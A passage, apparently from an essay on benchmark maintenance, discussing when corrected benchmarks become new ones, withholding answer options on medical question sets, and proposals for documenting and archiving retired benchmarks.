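The need to link versions limits how many questions a correction can remove. When more than half are removed, the remainder is in effect a new benchmark, and a new name would mislead fewer readers than a new version number. Vendrow and colleagues, for example, kept only 248 of the 600 questions they sampled from VQA v2.0, a set of questions about photographs.

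Nananukul and Kejriwal would keep the medical benchmarks even though every model they tested, including the weakest, answers nearly half of the questions correctly. When they withheld the answer options on three of the four sets, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, so the same questions again left plenty of room for improvement. Withholding the options is a good way to get more use out of expert-written questions, but it starts a new series of scores, because results from the two formats are not comparable. It also requires a language model to grade the free-text answers, which carries the risks that Omni-MATH-2 revealed.

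San Joaquin and colleagues want the maintainers of a retired benchmark to publish their reasons for retiring it, suggest a replacement and explain how to read past scores. If the maintainers are no longer active, a public body such as the EU's AI Office could do this and keep a list of retired benchmarks. San Joaquin and colleagues also ask that the files stay available for research. Without the questions, the grader and the stored answers, nobody could re-score the old results if another fault were found.
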